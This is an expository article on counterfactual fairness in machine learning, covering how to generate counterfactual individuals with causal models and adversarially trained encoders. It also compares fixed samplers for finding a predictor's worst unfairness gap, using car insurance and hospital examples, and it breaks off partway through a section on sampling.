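# Adversarial selection of counterfactual individuals to find a predictor's worst unfairness

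## Counterfactual individuals and the gap between their predictions

Counterfactual fairness is a standard for judging models whose predictions affect people. A model fails if its prediction for a person differs from its prediction for an imagined version of that person with another age, sex or ethnicity.

A car insurer has a trained price model and a 45-year-old customer who pays €500 a year. The insurer wants to know what the model would charge the same driver at 20 or at 69. No driver is both 45 and 20, so the insurer has to construct a 20-year-old version of the customer, called a *counterfactual individual*, run the model on it and compare the two prices. Age is continuous and a tester may care about several attributes together, so there are usually too many versions to construct them all, and a poor selection can miss the largest price difference. One line of research trains a second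 model to select the versions whose prices differ most from the real customer's price.

The price model is the *predictor*, written h. Age is the *sensitive attribute*, written A, meaning the characteristic that should not change the prediction. Its possible values form the *sensitive space*. Whether an insurer should treat age as sensitive is a legal and moral question that has to be answered before the mathematics can be applied.

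### Why deleting the attribute is not enough

A model can still charge drivers by age after age is deleted from its inputs, because the remaining inputs contain information about age. For example, young drivers may own different cars from old ones and drive different distances.

*Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017), the paper that introduced the standard, gives an insurance example in which deleting race from a model's inputs can introduce unfairness into a world that had none. Aggressive drivers have more accidents, and they also like red cars. People of a certain race like red cars too, but they are no more aggressive than anyone else and have no more accidents. An insurer that predicts accidents from the colour of the car alone will overcharge people of that race. Adding race as an input fixes this. In a linear model, regressing on colour and race together is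 equivalent to regressing on aggressiveness, because knowing the driver's race lets the regression separate the two reasons for owning a red car.

The same authors used survey data on 21,790 students at American law schools to predict first-year grades from entrance-exam scores and earlier grades, leaving out race and sex. Changing a student's race in a causal model fitted to the data still shifted the predictions, though less than when race was an input. Changing sex made little difference, because the fitted link between sex and the scores was weak.

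### From a real driver to a counterfactual one

To build the 20-year-old version of a driver, one needs an account of what age affects. Grari, Lamprier and Detyniecki (2020), in *Adversarial Learning for Counterfactual Fairness*, use a small causal graph that is common in this literature. It has four variables: the sensitive attribute A, the person's features X (car, mileage and so on), the outcome Y (here, the cost of the driver's claims) and a *latent code* U, which stands for everything relevant about the person that does not depend on A. The arrows are

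$$A \to X, \qquad A \to Y, \qquad U \to X, \qquad U \to Y.$$

There is no arrow between A and U. This matters because if U contained information about the driver's real age, changing the age from 45 to 20 would not remove it, and the counterfactual driver would still partly reflect an age of 45.

Computing a counterfactual from the graph takes three steps, which Kusner and colleagues adopt from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Grari and colleagues test their method partly on invented insurance data, and one of their equations can illustrate the steps. Without random noise, the equation sets a car's horsepower to 200 + 5 × age + 5 × restlessness, where restlessness is one component of U. Suppose a 45-year-old driver has a 430-horsepower car.

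1. *Abduction*: infer U from what is known about the driver. Here 430 = 200 + 225 + 5 × restlessness, so restlessness is 1.
2. *Action*: set A to the new value, 20, whatever its real value was.
3. *Prediction*: regenerate the features from the old U and the new A. The horsepower becomes 200 + 100 + 5 = 305.

The tester then runs the predictor on a 20-year-old with a 305-horsepower car. The causal model used for regeneration is called the *generator*. If the equations include noise, the features no longer determine U exactly, so abduction gives a probability distribution over codes. On real data, a neural network usually has to learn this inference.

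The third step distinguishes this test from a cruder one that flips the attribute and leaves every other feature unchanged. *Counterfactual Situation Testing* (Alvarez and Ruggieri, 2025) gives the example of a bank that rejects a woman with a salary of 35,000 and an account balance of 7,048, using a classifier that does not take gender as an input. Flipping her gender alone cannot change the output, so the classifier would pass the cruder test no matter how much it disadvantaged women. Under the causal equations that Alvarez and Ruggieri assume, her male counterfactual has a salary of 50,796 and a balance of 13,852, and the bank may well make a different decision based on those figures.

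Those higher figures are reliable only if the equations behind them are correct. Kusner and colleagues concede that such equations generally cannot be falsified, even by experimenting on every variable, because infinitely many sets of equations fit the same data. *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges With Causal Fairness* (2022) makes the more pessimistic argument that often no causal model with independent noise terms can capture the correct counterfactuals.

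### The definition, and how it differs from demographic parity

Write Ŷ for the prediction, and Ŷ with the subscript A←a′ for the prediction after someone sets A to a′ and regenerates the features. Kusner and colleagues call a predictor counterfactually fair if, for every person with features x and attribute value a,

$$\Pr(\hat{Y}_{A\leftarrow a'} = y \mid x, a) \;=\; \Pr(\hat{Y}_{A\leftarrow a} = y \mid x, a)$$

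for every prediction y and every value a′ that A can take. In words: given everything known about this person, the chance of each prediction is the same whether the person keeps the real attribute value or has any other. The part after the bar is identical on both sides. It describes the real person, and its job is to pin down U.

The gap compares predictions for the same person at different ages, not for two people of different ages who have the same features. Suppose there is one feature, X = A + U, and the predictor outputs λU for some constant λ. Two people with the same x but ages a and a′ have different codes U, x − a and x − a′, so their predictions differ by λ|a − a′|. But each person's own prediction would be the same at any other age because it depends only on U, so the predictor is counterfactually fair.

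As that example suggests, the simplest way to meet the definition is to predict only from things that A does not influence. This reduces accuracy somewhat. On the law-school data, the root-mean-square error was 0.873 with all inputs and 0.894 without race and sex, compared with 0.918 and 0.929 for two predictors built to be counterfactually fair.

*Demographic parity*, an older and more common criterion, compares groups. For a binary attribute it requires P(Ŷ | A = 0) = P(Ŷ | A = 1), so young drivers as a group must get the same distribution of prices as old drivers. Suppose half the drivers in each age group are cautious and half are aggressive. A model charges cautious drivers €500 when young and €600 when old, and aggressive drivers €600 when young and €500 when old. In both age groups half the drivers pay €500 and half pay €600, so demographic parity holds. But every driver would pay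 €100 more or less at the other age. Kusner and colleagues make the same criticism of averages in general, noting that the average effect can be zero when half the population suffers strong discrimination and the other half benefits from it.

In the graph above, the implication does hold in the other direction, because U has the same distribution at every age. If nobody's prediction depends on age, the groups' predictions have the same distribution too. Researchers disagree about how close this brings the two criteria, as the titles *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* (2022) and *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) show.

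Group rates can also mislead when something outside the graph influences both the attribute and the decision. *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi, 2020) describes a hypothetical system for firing teachers. The sensitive attribute is the starting level of a teacher's class, and the school's neighbourhood affects both that level and the firing decision. The firing rate is 0.058 for both teachers of weak classes and teachers of strong ones. But the rate would be 0.13 if every teacher had a weak class and 0.0437 if every teacher had a strong one.

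### The gap, its mean and its maximum

The definition is all or nothing, and real predictors nearly always miss it by some amount. For yes-or-no decisions one can count the people whose decision would flip; *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) describes such a measure, the Unfairness Score. For prices the size of the change matters too. Grari and colleagues use the squared difference, which for person i and a counterfactual value a′ is

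$$\text{gap}_i(a') = \big(h(x_i, a_i) - h(x_i^{a'}, a')\big)^2,$$

where the superscript marks the features that the generator produces for a′. The *mean gap* of a person is the average of this quantity over the sensitive space, and the *worst gap* is its largest value there. If the predictor meets the definition exactly and the inferred code is exact, both are zero. Short of that they can be very far apart.

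The table compares two invented price models for the 45-year-old driver, over the 50 whole-number ages from 20 to 69. Gaps are in squared euros.

| Age given to the driver | Number of ages | Price, model P | Gap, model P | Price, model Q | Gap, model Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 (real age) | 1 | €500 | 0 | €500 | 0 |
| 20 | 1 | €510 | 100 | €570 | 4,900 |
| All other ages | 48 | €510 | 100 | €500 | 0 |
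| Mean gap | | | 98 | | 98 |
| Worst gap | | | 100 | | 4,900 |

An insurer who looks only at the mean gap cannot tell these models apart. Model P adds €10 at all other ages, while model Q adds €70 at a single age and nothing at the others. More attributes make the problem worse. Suppose there is a second sensitive attribute with 50 possible values, and model Q adds its €70 at only one of the 2,500 combinations. The mean gap falls to 1.96, a typical difference of €1.40, but the worst gap is still 4,900. A tester who tries a few dozen combinations at random will probably miss the one where model Q adds €70.

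Published fairness scores are often averages of averages. The main fairness measure in Grari and colleagues' experiments takes each test person's mean gap, over 1,000 sampled values when the attribute is continuous, and then averages these means across people. The score can therefore be low even if someone's worst gap is large.

### Min-max training

Ordinary training adjusts one set of parameters to make an error as small as possible. Min-max training has two sets of parameters acting on the same quantity, one lowering it and the other raising it:

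$$\min_\theta \max_\phi \; \big[\, \text{prediction error}(\theta) + \lambda \cdot \text{expected gap}(\theta, \phi) \,\big].$$

Here θ are the parameters of the predictor, φ are the parameters of a distribution over sensitive values, and λ sets the weight of fairness relative to accuracy. Training alternates between updating φ and updating θ. With model Q, a step on φ shifts probability towards age 20, where the gap is, and a step on θ then shrinks the €70 surcharge. If the largest remaining gap is at 69, later steps on φ should move probability there. This approach is appealing because if the largest gap is small, all the others must be small too. However, the formula doesn't guarantee that the steps on φ will reach the largest gap.

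### Whether the counterfactual person is well defined

All of this assumes that "the same person with another race or sex" means something definite, and some critics think it does not. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, object that an arrow in a causal diagram from sex to choice of university department presupposes two separate things, either of which could be altered without changing how the other works. They argue that many supposed effects of sex are part of what sex is as a social status, much as belief in the resurrection is part of Catholicism and not a result of it. Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, add that switching someone's race requires a theory of what race is, and that perhaps the only theory compatible with the switch treats race as a biological trait, which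 they consider scientifically outdated. Alvarez and Ruggieri reply that the critics overlook how a generated counterfactual lets salary and other features change along with the attribute. This answers the charge that everything else is held fixed, but it still treats salary as an effect of the attribute, which Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reject. Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, answer more directly by treating race as a coarse description of finer facts, such as appearance, ancestry and social position, in the way that "red" is a coarse description of crimson and scarlet. Changing someone's race then means changing some of those finer facts, so the two should be expected to change together, just as a crimson object cannot turn blue and stay crimson. This seems right, but somebody has to decide which facts make up race, and a different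 list can give a different worst gap. The problem is milder for age in car insurance, since a date of birth is at least a separate fact from the car.

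## Building the model that generates counterfactual individuals

The horsepower example used a known equation for how age and restlessness determine a driver's car. A real insurer has only records of each driver's features X, claims cost Y and age A, which don't include U. Grari and colleagues (2020 preprint, published in *Machine Learning* in 2023) first train neural networks to infer a code for each driver and to generate the same driver at another age. They then use the generated drivers to train the predictor.

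Some other methods generate data with the unfairness removed and train an ordinary predictor on it. Grari and colleagues object that small biases remain in such data, and that a predictor will use them whenever this improves its accuracy. They want their own generator to reproduce the influence of the sensitive attribute, because otherwise a tester couldn't use the counterfactual drivers to detect unfairness. In the Adult data, a set of US census records, the share of people with high incomes differs by 0.194 between the sexes. Switching everyone's sex in their generator changes the share by 0.183, compared with 0.005 for one of the generators that remove unfairness.

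The model starts from a *variational autoencoder*, which has two neural networks. The encoder takes a driver's record and outputs a probability distribution over codes. The decoder takes a code and an age and outputs a distribution over X and Y. Training adjusts both networks until the decoder can rebuild the original records from the codes. For a counterfactual, the encoder performs the abduction step, and the decoder performs the prediction step using the new age.

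### How a trace of the old age spoils the counterfactual

A decoder can rebuild every real driver perfectly and still generate the wrong counterfactuals. In the horsepower equation, a 45-year-old with a 430-horsepower car had a restlessness of 1, and would have had a 305-horsepower car at 20. Suppose the encoder mixes some age into the code c, in an amount k:

$$c = \text{restlessness} + k \times (\text{age} - 45).$$

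A decoder can compensate for this exactly by computing

$$\text{horsepower} = 200 + 225k + 5(1-k)\times \text{age} + 5c.$$

For any k, this formula gives the correct horsepower for every real driver. But changing the age from 45 to 20 while keeping the code fixed gives 305 + 125k. With k = 0.5, the 20-year-old gets a 367.5-horsepower car. With k = 1, the car keeps its 430 horsepower, because the decoder doesn't use age and the code is just horsepower in other units. A tester with that decoder would conclude that a price model based on horsepower treats all ages alike. The right answer requires k = 0, the only value that makes the code independent of age.

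In practice, ordinary autoencoder training doesn't prevent this kind of leak, and several research groups have found a strong correlation between U and A after training. The decoder already receives the age, so the code doesn't need to contain it. Training also discourages superfluous information through a penalty that pulls the codes towards a standard normal distribution, but this penalty is too weak to keep the age out.

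### Matching the codes of different groups

The earlier remedy was to compare the codes of different groups directly. *Maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) is a distance between two distributions that one can compute from samples. With a suitable choice of the functions that it averages, it is zero only if the distributions are the same. The remedy adds the penalty

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathrm{MMD}\big(q(u \mid A=a_k),\; p(u)\big),$$

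where K is the number of groups, q(u | A = a_k) is the distribution of codes in group k, and p(u) is the standard normal distribution. If every group's codes have the same distribution, then U is independent of A.

This works for two sexes because each group has thousands of codes. With exact ages, almost every driver is alone in their group, and a single code gives very little information about a distribution. Grari and colleagues considered sorting drivers into age bins but rejected the idea. If a bin covers ages 40 to 49, the penalty cannot detect a code that distinguishes a 41-year-old from a 49-year-old. If the bins are narrow, some will contain too few drivers for a reliable estimate, especially at unusual ages.

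The penalty also restricts the encoder. The encoder needs A as an input to estimate a group's codes correctly, but including A can encourage the leak. Leaving A out means assuming that U and A are independent given X and Y, which is usually false. For example, among drivers with 430-horsepower cars, the older ones must be less restless.

### Training an opponent to find the leak

Grari and colleagues replace the comparison of groups with a third network, the opponent, which predicts a driver's age from the code alone. The encoder then has to produce codes that make this prediction as poor as possible. No list of ages is necessary, because each driver supplies one code and one true age for the opponent to learn from. Writing q for the encoder, p for the decoder and r for the opponent, the objective is

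$$\min_{q,\,p}\;\max_{r}\;\; -\mathbb{E}\big[\lambda_x \log p(x\mid u,a)+\lambda_y \log p(y\mid u,a)\big]+\lambda_{m}\,\mathrm{MMD}\big(q(u),p(u)\big)+\lambda_{r}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log r(a\mid u)\big].$$

The averages run over real records and over codes that the encoder draws for them, and the user chooses the four weights λ. The first bracket measures how well the decoder rebuilds the features and the outcome. The MMD term pulls the pooled codes of the whole population towards a standard normal distribution, so it needs no groups. The last term is high when the opponent assigns a high probability to the true age, so the opponent is trained to raise it and the encoder to lower it.

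If the opponent is as good as possible, the average in the last term equals I(A;U) − H(A). I(A;U) is the mutual information between age and code, which is zero only if they are independent, and H(A) is a constant that depends only on the spread of ages in the data. An encoder trained against a perfect opponent therefore minimises the mutual information. For a continuous attribute, however, the actual opponent outputs only a mean and a variance for A, so it cannot detect a code that changes the shape of the age distribution but not its mean or variance.

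The networks are small. For the US Census data, the encoder has three hidden layers of 128, 64 and 32 units, the decoder has one of 64, and the opponent has two of 32 and 16. The code has five components. Training alternates between one step for the opponent and one step for the encoder and decoder, using the same batch of records for both. This min-max game is separate from the later one between the predictor and the learned sampler.

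### How much dependence remains

An ordinary correlation coefficient can miss a leak. If A is symmetric around zero and the code equals A², their correlation is zero, although the code reveals A up to its sign. Grari and colleagues therefore use the Hirschfeld–Gebelein–Rényi coefficient (HGR), which is the largest correlation obtainable after transforming both variables:

$$\mathrm{HGR}(U,A)=\sup_{f,\,g}\;\rho\big(f(U),\,g(A)\big),$$

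where ρ is the ordinary correlation and f and g range over all functions that give the two variables mean 0 and variance 1. HGR is 0 if U and A are independent and 1 if they are strictly dependent. Nobody can search all functions, so a further neural network estimates the coefficient, and a dependence that this network fails to find will not appear in the result.

The table gives averages over five random splits of the data, with X, Y and A as encoder inputs. The feature error measures how badly the decoder rebuilds X for people outside the training set.

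| Data | Sensitive attribute | HGR, no opponent | HGR, opponent | Feature error, no opponent | Feature error, opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Census | Share of women in a census tract | 0.57 | 0.31 | 0.169 | 0.162 |
| Motor | Driver's age | 0.90 | 0.29 | 0.253 | 0.470 |
| Crime | Share of an ethnic group in the population | 0.91 | 0.53 | 0.456 | 0.487 |
| Synthetic insurance | Policyholder's age | 0.95 | 0.23 | 0.679 | 0.680 |

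On all four datasets, the opponent removes much of the code's dependence on A, but not all of it. Squaring the HGR coefficient gives the share of the variance of some function of A that the best function of the code explains. On Motor, where A is age, this share is about 81% without the opponent and about 9% with it. On Crime, it is still 28% with the opponent, so the counterfactuals probably keep a noticeable trace of the real ethnic share, much like the 367.5-horsepower car above. HGR does not measure how much this distorts a prediction, since the decoder may rely heavily on the part of the code that depends on A or hardly at all.

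Independence also makes reconstruction less accurate. The feature error on Motor nearly doubles, and on Crime the error in rebuilding the outcome rises from 0.002 to 0.070. A low HGR is therefore good only if the decoder can still rebuild each person's data, since a code that was the same for everybody would have an HGR of 0 but contain no information about any individual.

With a binary attribute, one can compare the opponent with group matching. On the Adult data, when the encoder received all three inputs, HGR was 0.70 with no penalty, 0.70 and 0.72 with two versions of group matching, and 0.55 with the opponent. When the encoder received only X and A, however, one version of group matching did better than the opponent on Adult, with an HGR of 0.36 compared with 0.53.

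### What the encoder should receive

Most earlier methods infer the code from X and A. Grari and colleagues can also use Y because they need codes only while training the predictor, when the claims costs are already known. An insurer auditing a new customer's price doesn't have a claims cost yet, so it would need an encoder that works without Y.

On Motor, leaving Y out lowers HGR only slightly, from 0.29 to 0.25, but raises the error in rebuilding the outcome from 0.004 to 0.988. The resulting code contains almost no information about claims beyond what age and the car already provide.

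It is less clear whether the encoder should receive A as an input. With a binary attribute, adversarial training usually removed more of the code's dependence on A when A was left out. On Adult, for example, HGR fell from 0.55 to 0.18. With a continuous attribute, including A gave slightly lower values on three datasets out of four. Grari and colleagues suggest that the influence of a binary input is harder to remove than that of a continuous one, which is smoother. But the encoder needs A to do the abduction step properly, unless the other inputs reveal it. Inferring restlessness from a 430-horsepower car, for instance, requires the driver's age. Some of the low dependence on Adult may also reflect a less informative code, since the errors for both X and Y went up.

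The modeller must also choose how much of the person the code should preserve. The decoder outputs a distribution, so every generated driver contains fresh random noise. *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (2026) defends this with the example of a distracting neighbour who affects a student's homework. The neighbour is an external disturbance, so it need not carry over to the counterfactual student. If the features and the attribute determine the rest of the code exactly, counterfactual fairness then reduces to demographic parity among people with the same code. A user can then correct an existing predictor with established group methods, though only for a finite list of groups. Fresh noise makes measurement harder because two draws of the same driver at the same age can differ, so the average squared gap can be positive even for a predictor that meets the definition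 of counterfactual fairness.

### Several generators can fit the same data

The counterfactuals can be wrong even if the opponent succeeds completely and U is independent of A. This is because counterfactuals are often not *identifiable*, meaning that the observed data and the stated assumptions together do not determine their values.

A 45-year-old with a restlessness of 3 has a 440-horsepower car. According to the equation, the same driver would have a 315-horsepower car at 20. Suppose that restlessness is distributed symmetrically around 1, and that a second generator reverses the scale for young drivers, so that a restlessness of 3 has the effect that −1 has in the original equation. The second generator produces exactly the same distribution of cars at every age, and its code is just as independent of age, but it gives this driver a 295-horsepower car at 20. Because the distributions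 match, more records of cars and ages would not help anyone choose between 315 and 295.

With a continuous attribute such as age, requiring the decoder to change smoothly can rule out such a sudden reversal, but it doesn't determine the counterfactuals when the code has two or more components. Rotating a standard normal distribution leaves it unchanged, so a generator can rotate the code gradually as age increases without changing the code's distribution at any age. Each rotation fits the data equally well and gives different counterfactuals. Grari and colleagues use a five-dimensional standard normal as the target distribution for their codes and offer no formal guarantee of identification. They argue that the counterfactuals are identifiable once one has exactly inferred the joint distribution of U, A, X and Y. That seems to assume the hardest step has already been done, because the rotated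 codes correspond to different joint distributions that fit the data equally well.

Ma, Melnychuk and colleagues (2023), in *Consistent End-to-End Estimation for Counterfactual Fairness*, make this their main objection to autoencoder methods and avoid latent codes. They separate the features that the sensitive attribute may influence, called mediators, from those it does not. Their generator takes a person's record and outputs the mediators for every value of the attribute. A second network, the discriminator, classifies which mediators are real and which are generated. The generator is trained to make this classification as hard as possible, so a man's generated female mediators come to resemble those of real women with the same other features.

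They prove that with a single continuous mediator m, which rises or falls steadily with one hidden cause, the generator converges to one of two answers:

$$m' = F_{a'}^{-1}\big(F_a(m)\big) \qquad\text{or}\qquad m' = F_{a'}^{-1}\big(1-F_a(m)\big).$$

F_a(m) is the person's rank among similar people with attribute value a. One answer keeps the rank and the other reverses it, giving 315 and 295 horsepower in the example. The proof also assumes that nothing hidden influences both the attribute and the mediator. Since the data cannot show which answer is right, Ma and colleagues train ten generators and penalise the predictor using the one that makes it look most unfair. Their method maximises unfairness over generators for a given change of attribute, whereas the learned sampler tries to maximise it over attribute values.

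The approach makes explicit what the data leave open, and it has no code through which the old attribute could leak. But its guarantee is narrow, because several mediators allow a continuum of possible answers, and the Adult experiment has five mediators, including marital status and occupation. Even in the simple case, ten training runs may not reach both answers, since the outcome depends on the starting weights and the optimiser. In simulations on law-school data, the method beat its rivals, including that of Grari and colleagues, by up to about 30% on a score combining accuracy and fairness. However, the simulated mediators contained very little noise, and the two answers are nearly the same when the mediators vary little among similar people. The method also requires a categorical attribute, because the generator has one output for each value.

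Kher, V and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Counterfactually Fair Models via Improved Generation with Neural Causal Models*, keep the latent code and handle continuous attributes. A neural causal model represents each causal mechanism by its own network. Here one network generates X from A and U, and another draws U given a person's X and A. Training combines four losses:

- The generated features at each age must have the same distribution as the real ones.
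- The combination of features, age and inferred code must have the same distribution as when the code is drawn at random, independently of age. This pushes the inferred code towards independence without an opponent.
- If everyone is given the age of 20, the resulting cars must have the same distribution as the cars of real 20-year-olds.
- An optional loss keeps each counterfactual close to the person's real features.

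The third loss is useful because it detects the leak described earlier. With k = 1, the 20-year-old versions of all drivers keep their present cars, which real 20-year-olds do not have. The third loss cannot detect the reversed generator, because its 20-year-olds have the right cars as a group. The fourth loss would be lower for 315 horsepower than for 295, since 315 is closer to the real 440. That is a reasonable tie-breaker, but nothing in the data supports it, and giving this loss too much weight would pull the counterfactuals towards the real person and make gaps look smaller than they are.

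Kher and colleagues use MMD throughout, which suggests that the problem with the earlier remedy was the division into groups, not the distance. Their experiments on the synthetic insurance data and the Crime data do not show whether their generator is better than the one by Grari and colleagues, because the comparison they plot uses their own generator on both sides and changes only the fairness penalty.

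### When the causal graph is uncertain

All these methods need someone to supply a causal graph. With ten variables there are about 4.2 × 10¹⁸ possible graphs, and experts may agree on only a few of the arrows. In *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty*, Valério, Zerva and colleagues (2025) audit a predictor under many graphs. They repeatedly resample the data, run an algorithm on each sample to infer causal graphs, and keep every graph that fits both the algorithm's result for that sample and the user's restrictions. They then fit a causal model to each graph, generate one counterfactual per person from each model, and report how much the results vary.

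In a simulation with a binary attribute and two features, Valério and colleagues counted how many of a logistic regression's negative decisions became positive when the attribute changed. With no restrictions on the graph, the average was 21% (95% interval 0 to 60%). Requiring only that the attribute come before the features in the causal order raised the average to 58% (50 to 67%). Forbidding the arrow from the attribute to one of the features lowered it to 0.4% (0 to 7%). A narrow interval therefore means only that the permitted graphs agree, and one mistaken restriction can produce a confident verdict of fairness. The method is useful for showing how much an audit depends on such restrictions, but it assumes that there are no hidden variables, and they test it only on binary attributes.

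*Fairness under Graph Uncertainty* (Chikahara, 2026) requires less causal knowledge but gives a weaker guarantee. The user sorts the variables into clusters, and an algorithm infers a partial graph over the clusters, which takes far fewer statistical tests than inferring a graph over single variables. Some edges in the partial graph have no direction, so several sets of variables might be the right one to adjust for. Training penalises the predictor for the largest unfairness found under any of these sets. The method needs no counterfactual individuals, because it compares the distribution of predictions for the whole population under different values of the attribute. This makes it easier to apply when the graph is uncertain, but opposite effects on different people can cancel out, as they can under demographic parity.

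## Sampling sensitive values from a fixed distribution

Once the generator can produce any driver at any age, the insurer can use it to train the price model. Training minimises the usual prediction loss plus a penalty for price differences between versions of the same driver:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\Big[\,\ell\big(h_\theta(x_i,a_i),\,y_i\big)+\lambda\;\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim P'}\big[\text{gap}_i(a')\big]\Big].$$

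Here m is the number of drivers, ℓ is the prediction loss (such as the squared error in predicting claim costs), and λ is the weight of the penalty. P′ is the distribution that the comparison ages are sampled from. It is a *fixed sampler* if it stays the same throughout training.

In each training step, Grari and colleagues infer a code for each driver, draw one age from P′, and generate the driver twice from that code, once at the real age and once at the drawn age. The penalty is the squared difference between the two predictions, and only the predictor's parameters change in response. Regenerating the driver at the real age, instead of using the actual record, makes decoder errors less likely to look like effects of age. If the decoder makes every car slightly too powerful, for example, the error affects both predictions.

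With λ = 0, this is ordinary training. At the other extreme, Kher and colleagues point out that a predictor can bring the penalty to zero by giving everyone the same price. The choice of P′ matters between these extremes, where training removes some differences but not others.

### Listing every value

If the attribute has only a few values, sampling is unnecessary. In *When Worlds Collide*, Russell, Kusner and colleagues (2017) wanted a predictor that was approximately fair under several competing causal models. For each person and each causal model, they added up a penalty over every other value of the attribute. Their experiments on law-school grades and reoffending included only Black and white people, so each person had one other value.

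They penalise a difference d between two predictions by max(0, |d| − ε), where ε is a tolerance. The tolerance can change which predictor looks worse. Model P adds €10 at each of 49 ages, and model Q adds €70 at one. The absolute differences add up to €490 for P and €70 for Q with no tolerance, but to €0 and €50 with a tolerance of €20. The tolerance stops many small differences from outweighing a large one, without changing the list of ages.

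Russell and colleagues warn that too large a λ makes training numerically unstable and the predictor less accurate, so they search for the smallest λ that meets their fairness condition. In their experiments, they required the condition to hold for 95% of people, so the other 5% could include those with the largest gaps.

In *Counterfactual Reasoning for Fair Clinical Risk Prediction*, Pfohl, Duan and colleagues (2019) listed the sensitive values on a larger scale, using the hospital records of 129,633 patients. They predicted which patients would stay at least seven days and which would die in hospital. With six categories of race and ethnicity, each patient had five counterfactual versions. They penalized the squared difference in log-odds between a patient and a counterfactual version only when the version's generated outcome matched the patient's real one.

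The listing almost eliminated the measured differences for both long stays and deaths. For long stays, raising λ from 0 to 10 cut the average penalty from 0.0237 to 0.00002. The model's AUC, the chance that it ranks a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it, stayed at 0.843 for long stays but fell from 0.859 to 0.800 for deaths.

Listing the K values also bounds the worst gap, which is at most K times the mean gap because no single gap can exceed the total. Model Q reaches this limit with K = 50, where its worst gap is 4,900 and its mean gap is 98. With six groups, the worst gap is at most six times the mean, so a very small mean is reassuring.

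Testing every combination of sensitive values is difficult because there can be so many. Pfohl and colleagues treated race, sex and age separately rather than combining their categories, which would give 48 versions of each patient. Dong and Quan (2026), in *Efficient and Interpretable Transformer for Counterfactual Fairness*, report that repeating a calculation for every category takes significant time and memory. They found a shortcut that reduced a training epoch (one pass through the data) from 53 to 14 seconds on business insurance data with seven credit-score categories. However, their method changes only the attribute, without regenerating the other features, and they say it does not extend naturally to continuous attributes.

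Listing every value is still practical when the only sensitive attribute is age, with 50 whole-number values. A training set of 4,000 drivers then needs 200,000 comparisons per epoch, which is easy for a small network. With three attributes of 50 values each, covering every combination takes 500 million comparisons per epoch.

### Cutting a continuous attribute into bins

Grouping nearby values is a common way to shorten the list. Pfohl and colleagues divide age into four groups: 18–29, 30–44, 45–64 and 65–89. Dong and Quan use nine age bands in their bank fraud experiment.

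Narrow bins contain too few people, but this matters less for the penalty than for training the generator, because a trained generator can supply a counterfactual at an age that few real people have. Wide bins still hide the differences within them. In the hospital study, the penalty never compares a patient at 66 with the same patient at 88. The death rate rose from 0.7% in the two youngest groups to 2.5% in the next and 3.6% in the oldest, so it may well vary a lot within the oldest group too.

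*Unbiased Binning for Fairness-aware Attribute Representation* (2025) notes that equal-width bins have long been standard and that badly chosen bins can magnify bias in later analysis. It proposes choosing boundaries that give every bin the same mix of demographic groups. The comparison between ages 66 and 88 would still be missing. For a single attribute such as age, it seems better to list every year or sample exact ages.

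### Sampling from the observed distribution

Sampling avoids both the long list and the bins, but it requires choosing a distribution. Grari and colleagues reject the obvious choice, the distribution of ages in the training data, because rare values would hardly count, so training could leave the predictor unfair at those values.

In the hospital data, about 54% of the patients are white and 4% are Black. If the comparison values followed these proportions, a patient's white version would appear over 13 times as often as their Black version, and only 4% of draws for a patient who isn't Black would compare them with their Black version. That comparison matters because, in the model trained without the fairness penalty, changing other patients to Black raised the predicted chance of a long stay on average, and changing a Black patient to any other group lowered it. Listing the values gives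 that comparison the same weight as the others.

The problem is more extreme for the synthetic insurance data, where ages follow a normal distribution around 45. Even if the stated spread of 5 is a standard deviation and not a variance, only about one draw in 3.5 million would be below 20. With 4,000 drivers and one draw each per epoch, a comparison with a teenager would occur on average once in almost 900 epochs.

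Kher and colleagues nevertheless draw comparison values from a standard normal distribution, which they describe as computationally convenient. They normalise the data first. If this gives age a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, as normalisation usually does, the distribution they sample from almost exactly matches the observed one in the synthetic data. In the Crime data, the attribute is a population share, so a normal distribution will also sometimes produce impossible values, below 0% or above 100%.

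### Sampling uniformly

Grari and colleagues therefore use a uniform distribution for their fixed sampler, so every age in the chosen range is equally likely. This removes the bias against rare comparison values, but not against people whose own sensitive values are rare, because the outer average still runs over the training data. If 4% of patients are Black, only 4% of the comparisons start from a Black patient.

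What counts as "uniform" also depends on the scale. If income ranges from €0 to €1 million, a uniform sampler puts 90% of its draws above €100,000. Sampling the logarithm of income uniformly gives a very different distribution. The range matters too, because extending it to unusual ages leaves fewer draws for common ages and relies on the generator where it has little data.

Grari and colleagues worry mainly that with several sensitive attributes, most draws might fall where the predictor is already fair, leaving the difficult areas "insufficiently visited". Their experiments use one sensitive attribute at a time, so they don't test this argument, but simple arithmetic shows how far it holds.

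Suppose large gaps occur only when every sensitive attribute falls within a particular 10% of its range. With three attributes, that region makes up 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% of the sensitive space. A driver who gets one draw per epoch has about a 90% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰) of never getting a draw from that region in 100 epochs.

| Number of attributes | Share of space with large gaps | Chance that a given person gets no such draw in 100 epochs | Expected number of such draws per epoch among 5,000 people |
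|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.003% | 500 |
| 2 | 1% | 37% | 50 |
| 3 | 0.1% | 90% | 5 |
| 4 | 0.01% | 99% | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.001% | 99.9% | 0.05 |

The fourth column is more relevant to training than the third, which makes uniform sampling look hopeless for three attributes. All 5,000 people share one predictor, so a correction for one driver also changes the prices of similar drivers. With three attributes, the sampler makes about five useful draws per epoch and 500 over the whole run. Sharing a predictor helps less if the large gaps are in different places for different people, as Grari and colleagues expect, because fewer of the 500 draws are then relevant to any one driver. With five attributes, the sampler does miss the region, because it makes only about five useful draws in the entire run.

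### Low weight and noisy gradients

With three attributes, the bigger problem is that the region counts for so little in the objective. If the predictor adds €70 inside the region and nothing elsewhere, the mean squared gap is only 0.1% of 4,900 (70²), or 4.9.

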